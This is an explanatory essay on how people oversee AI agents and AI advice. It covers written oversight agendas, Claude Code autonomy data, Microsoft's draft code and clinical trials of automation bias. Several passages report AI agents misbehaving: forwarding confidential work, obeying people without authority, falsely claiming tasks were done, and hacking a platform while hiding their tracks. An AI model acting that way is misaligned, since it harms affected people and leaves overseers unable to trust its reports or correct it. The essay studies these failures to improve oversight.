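A summary showing that the agent declined 22 of 60 requests would look reasonable. She would have to think to sort the requests by sender to find that it had turned away 70% of the students and 20% of everyone else. By then, 14 students have gone without a meeting. She can offer them new appointments, but she can't undo every mistake an agent might make. In another version of the example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a plausible reason, and she can't get the copies back.

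Baum and colleagues call both checks reactive because the person responds to what the agent does. They would keep reactive checks for some situations and add "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person sets the terms before the agent starts. The agent responds well to proximal reasons, which concern each small action, but badly to distal reasons, which are the leader's broader commitments, so she has to convey those commitments in advance.

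### Sheridan's five functions

The idea builds on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides the supervisor's job into five functions:

1. Plan the task and how to do it, before the machine starts.
2. Teach the computer the plan. For an AI agent, this means configuring it and writing its instructions.
3. Monitor the machine as it works.
4. Intervene when something goes wrong.
5. Learn from the result what to do better next time.

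A driver supervising a partly automated car mostly monitors and intervenes, since the manufacturer has done nearly all the planning and teaching. Monitoring is the weakest part of supervising an agent. People's attention drifts, they get used to oddities that should worry them, and watching closely takes up the time the agent was meant to save. Intervention suffers too, because people can't correct problems they haven't noticed. Supervisors therefore do more good by planning and teaching before the agent acts, and by learning afterwards.

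Managers have long supervised people this way. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker advised them to set goals and limits, let subordinates get on with the job, and assess the results. But a human subordinate has professional training and picks up an organisation's unwritten rules. A new assistant in the research group would soon notice that the leader makes time for students, and the leader could ask whether the assistant understood why.

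Baum and colleagues argue that the professor can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so she has to write down her broader reasons. They may underestimate current models, which have learned much about professional norms from their training text. A model could probably infer that a professor cares about her students, but any inference about how she ranks them against a journalist with a deadline would still be a guess.

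### How people supervise coding agents

The best measurements of how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) tracked how long the agent worked in each turn before stopping. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

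At the time, users had to approve every action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Blockchain News reported that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed.

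This only partly fits Sheridan's theory. Experienced users stopped approving each action, as he might have expected, but they intervened more. They had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. People can do this when a typical turn lasts 45 seconds, but few will watch closely for 45 minutes, and nobody can constantly monitor an inbox agent that runs without stopping.

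The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Interrupting to add a forgotten detail is different from stopping the agent from deleting a file. Experience may also not fully explain the differences, because the most active users may have differed from others from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

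Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that staff intervened less because the agent needed less help. This fall is compatible with the rise among the public because the staff figure counts interventions per session, while the public figure compares new and experienced users by turn.

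Anthropic thinks people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. As evidence, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that a model could manage tasks that would take a person about five hours. That figure is not directly comparable with the 45 minutes for which an agent ran, because an agent might do five hours of human work in much less time.

Since then Anthropic has made "auto mode", which lets the agent work for longer without waiting for a person, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission requests, so manual review can become a habit. Later research by Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which gives the habit plenty of time to form. The company also reports that auto mode did at least as well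 as manual review on every measure it tested. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. If three in every hundred requests are harmful, a careful user who refuses those three has the same approval rate as a careless user who refuses three harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones. To judge how carefully people review requests, we need to know what share of the harmful ones they approve.

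### A written agenda

Instead of approving the agent's actions, the research leader could write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. This is a document setting out the conditions under which she lets the agent act for her. It has four kinds of content, and for her agent a first draft might include the following:

- Purposes: deal with routine mail, and protect her time for research.
- Limits on what the agent may do: it may decline requests from journalists, but it may not agree to speak at a conference.
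- Values to weigh when no rule settles the matter: the confidentiality of unpublished work, and the group's good relations with its collaborators.
- Conditions for escalation, meaning when to stop and ask her: a message from a lawyer, or a request that resembles nothing the agent has handled before.

The last item brings back reactive oversight, but only in situations she has chosen in advance. She still approves individual actions in those situations, and the agent can do its other work without waiting for her.

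Most of these entries are reasons that other reasons can outweigh. For example, the agent may normally decline a journalist, but not one who turns out to be an old collaborator. The leader could add that exception, but she could never list every exception in advance. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for an agenda that she can keep correcting, rather than a complete one.

Much of the agenda comes from her roles. As a university employee she has to respect its confidentiality rules, and as a supervisor she has to make time for her students. These roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a report is due to the group's funder. The agenda then has to specify which comes first, or that the agent should ask.

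The roles also matter for the puzzle about agent-neutral reasons. Because these reasons apply to everyone, a system's response to them doesn't show who is responsible for the system. Baum and colleagues answer that the agenda contains this leader's own reasons, which apply to her because she supervises these particular students. They accept that this answer works only when an identifiable person has such a role.

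After the agent has acted, the leader reviews what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose she sorts the week's refusals by sender and finds the pattern in the table. She had never written down that students come first, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. She now adds this rule and requires the agent to ask her before turning away the same student twice. She also notices that the agent has been forwarding the manuscript, so she forbids it to send unpublished work outside the group without her permission. She checks again the following week.

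The agent might show the leader a doubtful message before sending it, and she might review its work at the end of each day and look for patterns once a month. A new job or a new funder would call for a more thorough rewrite. Other people affected by the agent should also have a say, since a student may object to something the leader hasn't noticed.

This kind of inspection also happens after the fact, so it doesn't help the 14 students in the first week. It improves on a weekly total because she compares the agent's behavior with commitments she has written down, then changes the conditions for the next round. That works for mistakes she can tolerate once. If an action can't be undone, such as sending out a confidential manuscript, she has to set the limit or escalation condition before the agent starts.

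### Four ways the agenda can fail

For the agenda to work, the software has to meet three requirements. It must accept reasons that have exceptions, keep records that the leader can read against the agenda, and put her revisions into effect promptly. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure by where in the process they occur:

| Failure | What happens in the example | Who has to answer for it |
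|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes down that students come first. | The leader |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the software reduces it to a crude rule, or her revision never reaches the agent. | The provider of the agent |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction to keep the manuscript confidential and forwards it anyway. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda. | The leader if she neglected it, the provider if the records are unreadable |

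The four failures can look the same from outside. If the agent turns away a student in the third week, the leader has to find out whether the agenda covered the case, whether the agent received the current version and whether it acted against it. If the same thing happened in the second week, she should also ask why nobody noticed. Rewriting the agenda fixes only a failure of specification, so a leader who adds a paragraph after every mistake may overlook that the agent is ignoring what she has already written.

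Sometimes an agent does harm although nothing in the process has failed. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must still answer for the harm, even if she is not to blame.

Compliance failures are well documented. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, some disclosed sensitive information, and others reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. A leader who relies on an agent's own account of its week could therefore be misled, and would do better to check her sent mail folder.

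Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the three requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that people should wait to use an agent in high-stakes work until it can meet the requirements. Their example is fairly low-stakes, and their account covers only a single person in charge. A hospital or benefits office would need more than this account, because several people would share the supervision and the institution itself would assign the agent's work.

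### Microsoft's draft code

The companies that make agents can also write some of the rules, as defaults for every user. Microsoft published a set for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document that aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

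Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model must also never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

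The ranking matters most when an agent could succeed by breaking a rule. Suppose the research leader asks her agent to arrange a newspaper interview by Friday, and the journalist will agree only in return for the confidential manuscript. An agent that puts the task first would send the manuscript, while one that follows Microsoft's ranking would report that it could not arrange the interview. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was thinking of a much more serious case, which he called a "warning shot". In July about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

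Microsoft asked for public comments on the draft over six weeks and left some questions open, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. It had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide the models it develops from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants from its models, but not of how they behave.

Even a model that followed the code perfectly could keep turning students away. It would accept correction, but the leader would have to notice the problem first. A general code can forbid an agent to resist her, but it can't specify what she cares about.

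### The illusion of control

A critic could say that rules written in advance give people only an illusion of control. The Cigna refusals carried a doctor's signature, but that was weak evidence of human control. An agent's agenda, inspection schedule and revision history would look far more convincing, but might be equally weak evidence. An organisation could produce all these documents to satisfy a regulator without changing anything the agent does.

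Baum and colleagues reply that three features of their proposal make a sham easier to recognise. A real agenda gives reasons and explains how they bear on one another, whereas a document written for show tends to be a flat list of rules. Real inspection follows the agent's behavior across many actions, so a file of completed checklists doesn't count. The person in charge also has to answer for harm even if they followed the procedure. They concede that none of these features prevents the illusion.

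Their reply also depends on someone examining what the agent did. A student who receives a polite refusal may not know that an agent wrote it, let alone that it refused most of the other students too. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that affected people need a recognised right to challenge the agent's actions and the resources to do so, and that the person in charge needs time to inspect what the agent does. Their proposal can't provide these conditions. An employer that adopts an agent to cut staff may be reluctant to pay for hours of inspection.

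The research leader can use the tracking condition to test whether her agenda controls the agent. If it does, changing the agenda should change what the agent does. She can add the line about students, leave everything else alone and count the refusals again. If the agent still turns away 70% of the students who ask for a meeting, the agenda is not controlling it.

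## How well professionals judge with AI advice

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on a person to notice when an AI system is wrong. But a person who can correct the system's errors can also replace its correct answers with wrong ones, so checking helps only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### The arithmetic of checking

Let e be the AI system's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer makes the results more accurate only if

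e · d > (1 − e) · f

Suppose an AI system gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects half of the 100 errors (50 cases) but wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct answers (18 cases), accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%. Now suppose a better system gets only 1% wrong. If its reviewer corrects 30% of the 10 errors (3 cases) and wrongly changes 2% of the 990 correct answers (about 20 cases), accuracy falls from 99% to 97.3%.

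The better system makes only ten errors, so even if this reviewer caught them all, changing 20 correct answers to wrong ones would make the overall results worse. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors improves the results only by changing fewer than one in 330 correct answers to wrong ones. As AI systems improve, it matters more that reviewers know when to leave an answer alone.

The inequality treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Reviewing the better system would still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer caught were, on average, at least seven times as harmful as those the reviewer introduced. The inequality also compares the reviewed answers with those of the AI system alone, but many hospitals would never let AI decide alone and only want to know whether doctors do better with its advice than without it. Experiments often find that doctors do better with the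 advice, but that the AI system does better alone than the doctors do with its help.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary (their standard deviation).

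On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations therefore did not, on average, achieve complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either does alone.

Results differed between decision tasks and creative tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better together than either did alone (g = 0.19), though this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, which a person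 and an AI can divide between them. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

The results also depended on whether people or the AI system did the task better alone. In one group of experiments with the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, human checking adds most where the AI system is weaker than the person, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

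Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, read and analyse the papers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the two analyses overlap, so they don't show that collaboration has become worse. The second analysis used almost entirely different experiments, which makes the overall pattern more credible.

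Combinations of a person and an AI system did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments in which they divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught.

### Trials of doctors using language models

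Most later work responds to a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians six written cases and randomly assigned half of the physicians to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

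The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little from a model that did so well. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. A later trial had a better result. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 percentage points on decisions about how to manage patients, and added about two minutes per case.

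Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. The 70 doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when they saw the AI system's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after giving their own. The AI system alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group that saw its opinion. The better design closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI system, but there was still no sign that doctors using the system did better than the system alone.

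*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports enough detail to put numbers into the checking inequality. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

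But the paper's counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors avoided 31 of its 92 errors, so d was about 34%. Their final answer differed from CORA's in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, so f was about 10%. The doctors learned a lot from CORA, but they made 36 fewer correct decisions than they would have by simply accepting its answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
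|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the counts) |

The scoring differs between trials, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study later extended with newer models, had 101 American generalists write treatment plans for cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but even with newer models, doctors who used AI scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

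Wu and colleagues found the reason in the chat records. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Complementary performance was therefore possible, because the doctors and the model made different mistakes.

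The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' disadvantage because it penalised plans that omitted counselling or follow-up, which a generalist may regard as the specialist's job. Written cases also suit a language model, because all the relevant information is in the text and the doctor can't examine the patient.

### The Penda clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see most patients without a doctor. Its software, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes while the officer types. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

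*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits, some to officers who had the software and some to officers who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one avoided in every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the software. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda, and others for OpenAI, which makes the model.

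*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, with 103 clinical officers and about 9,300 patients in the main analysis. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not show whether patients benefited.

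The officers with AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Reviewers in the earlier study also judged care from the records, so part of the improvement they found may have been in the record-keeping. A benefit to patients is also hard to detect because most people in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a baby had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, but catching one such case would barely change a 14-day average.

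The two studies show what AI advice adds to a clinical officer's work. Neither measured how the model would have done alone, so they don't show whether having an officer involved improves on the model's own results.

### Following wrong advice

The best-known failure is automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

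An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In an eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, and 39% when they used an AI system that had failed to mark those cancers.

Professionals followed wrong advice before language models existed, and they follow it from people as well as machines. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another experiment, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

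Some of the largest effects come from nursing experiments that the researchers who ran them described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, July 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the rest. Sometimes they also saw an AI system's percentage estimate of the patient's risk, annotations on the patient's readings, or both.

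When the predictions were most accurate, nurses did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of 100% on this scale means that a nurse no longer distinguishes patients who are safe from those who are not, and a bigger drop means that the nurse is more concerned about the safe patients than the others. The AI system struggled with some cases that nurses otherwise found easy. When it got those cases wrong, the nurses did too, so the two did not complement each other as they should have.

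These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but they don't measure how much harm this does in practice. In the mammography experiment, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### Anchoring on early advice

The nurses seem to have kept thinking. The researchers found no sign that they were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision over, and the prediction appears to have changed how they assessed the patient. This is closer to anchoring than to automation bias, a term that suggests someone has stopped thinking. In anchoring, a person makes their own judgement but starts from the first answer they encounter and doesn't move far enough from it.

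Anchoring on AI advice does not always do harm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the advice first did slightly better overall than those who saw it later, though the difference could be due to chance, and they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This was probably because the advice was usually good, and so a good place to start. Anchoring becomes dangerous when the AI system is wrong, and an average score is a poor measure of how doctors do in those cases.

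The person's judgment can also sway the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers still influenced its analysis. A doctor who receives their own opinion back as a second opinion may become more confident without good reason.

### Rejecting good advice

In the trials that also scored the AI alone, most of the lost accuracy came from doctors not using correct advice. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors who started with a wrong answer kept it or chose another wrong one in 61 of the 171 cases in which CORA was right. In Wu and colleagues' trial, doctors exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4, and some who had access to it never used it.

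The evidence from Penda comes from real patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged the officer's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. Only 232 responses ignored the advice completely, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases the officer had followed some or all of it. Since nearly all of the advice was good, the usual fault was probably that officers followed only part of it.

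Clinicians sometimes have good reason to distrust alerts. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who keeps answering false alarms will be slow to answer the next one. Penda's software also raised red alerts too readily in early testing, so Penda had to relax the rules about missing details of a patient's history.

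### Rare errors and little time

Reviewers may become less vigilant as errors become rare. A reviewer who checks 50 answers a day from a system that is right 99% of the time will see two or three errors in a working week. At a detection rate of 30%, the reviewer will catch fewer than one of them on average. Because nearly every answer is correct, the reviewer learns to trust the system, much as a driver stops watching the road after months of good automated driving.

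It is uncertain how much doctors' vigilance falls, because experimenters include many AI errors to have enough to study, so their participants are probably more suspicious than a doctor who has not seen the system fail in weeks. The 30% and 50% in the arithmetic above are therefore illustrations, and a hospital would have to measure its own rates.

Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more common. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning that the advice was supposed to save.

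Advice can come too late to be useful. Penda first considered running the software when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The clinics now run the check each time the officer finishes a section of the notes. In the randomised trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. If every visit took two minutes longer, as cases did in the GPT-4 trial of 92 physicians, Penda's thousand or so daily visits would take up about 33 more hours of clinicians' time a day.

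### Does routine use erode skill?

A reviewer has to be able to do a task to recognise mistakes in it, and that ability might fade if the machine does most of the work. The first direct evidence of such a loss came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

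In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported how often experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas when working without AI. According to Sánchez's review, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the design can't show that AI caused it. The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The season or workload could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss would last.

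A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
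|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

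The trial is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software, whereas the Polish centres were using it routinely and their doctors may have come to rely on it.

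Professionals can also learn from AI advice. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first output was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, as officers learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. The difference from colonoscopy may be that the colonoscopy software does some of the looking for the doctor, while AI Consult points out what officers missed after they have done their own work.

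### Do the usual remedies work?

Designers most often propose that an AI system explain its answers. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In a 2026 analysis, they found that AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave an explanation, but they did not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. For the nurses, annotations on the patient's readings did not significantly change the effect of a prediction, good or bad.

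An explanation helps a reviewer only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. In the CORA study, doctors' decisions were strongly associated with whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA's and 92% if they did not. The 35% figure comes from just 23 decisions, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so wrong answers with apparent support may simply have been more plausible.

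Showing the system's confidence should help professionals if confidence is low on the cases the system gets wrong, but it also makes a confident error more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing confidence had no significant effect. The nurses saw a similar display, a percentage risk for each patient, and followed it whether it was right or wrong.

Asking professionals to judge before they see the advice has shown little or no benefit in protecting against anchoring. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between judging first and seeing the advice first. The doctors in the CORA study always answered first, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA wrongly contradicted it. The practice does leave a record of what the professional thought unaided, so a hospital can see whether skills are fading and which way people change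 their minds.

Training has not been enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them could consult AI suggestions that contained serious errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Penda had more success with practical support. Its software became more beneficial after the clinics began actively encouraging officers to use it, although encouragement mainly addresses the problem of officers ignoring good advice.

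The remaining remedy is to plant errors in reviewers' work and record who catches them. None of the trials described here tested whether this keeps professionals alert in daily practice, but it would at least measure d. If a system errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day needs about 200 working days to see 100 real errors. Planting two errors a day would provide 100 in ten weeks. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient.

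Reviewers who expect traps may also reject more good answers. With the 99% accurate system, raising the detection rate from 30% to 60% would save 3 more cases in 1,000, but raising the share of good answers spoiled from 2% to 3% would lose about 10. A hospital therefore needs to measure f as well, for instance by mixing in old cases whose correct answers it knows.

The researchers who ran the nurse experiments recommend doing such tests before a hospital buys the software. In their method, Joint Activity Testing, professionals work through cases on which the AI system does well, moderately and badly, and testers report the results for each group separately. This costs more than testing the software alone, and the researchers have an interest in its adoption because they are developing tools for it. But a single average would have hidden their main finding, that nurses could do much better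 or much worse with the same system depending on whether it was right.

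## Who is answerable when joint control fails

A hospital that tests its reviewers will find that they miss some of the AI system's errors. When one of those errors harms a patient, the reviewer who signed the result may have had little chance of catching it, and the developers may have been unable to predict it. This may leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly answer for the harm, even though the reviewer is easy to blame.

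### The argument for a gap

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, whose argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or check their behavior.
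3. Therefore it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

With ordinary products, it is usually clear who is responsible. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The candle's expected behavior marks where the user's control ends and the manufacturer's begins. Matthias contrasts this with lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do that, and errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error.

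The second premise is weaker than it looks. A manufacturer that can't predict each error can still decide whether to sell the lift and how to limit its learning. Many medical programs also don't learn in use, because the supplier freezes them before sale. The difficulty with those programs is that nobody can easily see why they give a particular answer.

Matthias considered having an expert check every answer from a program that looks for lung cancer cells, but he dismissed this "trivial solution" because the program was meant for places with no pathologist. Many hospitals now use AI alongside experts, so this solution has become normal practice. Trials of doctors with AI advice suggest that it often fails, because the expert can take on responsibility for the answer without being able to catch the errors.

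The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument is:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
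2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine made a choice they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real choices but is too young to be fully responsible for them. He concedes that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, whose commander accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He also concedes that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects that person to be removed as combat gets faster.

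The third premise is the most doubtful. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it may choose targets unlawfully is at least reckless, just as a drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drink. Sparrow could reply that recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, and that nobody in his example is guilty of the greater wrong. That reply has some force, but it leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than the one he describes, because the commander would still be answerable for a serious wrong.

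### Four kinds of gap

"Responsible" can mean several things, so someone can close one gap and leave others open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

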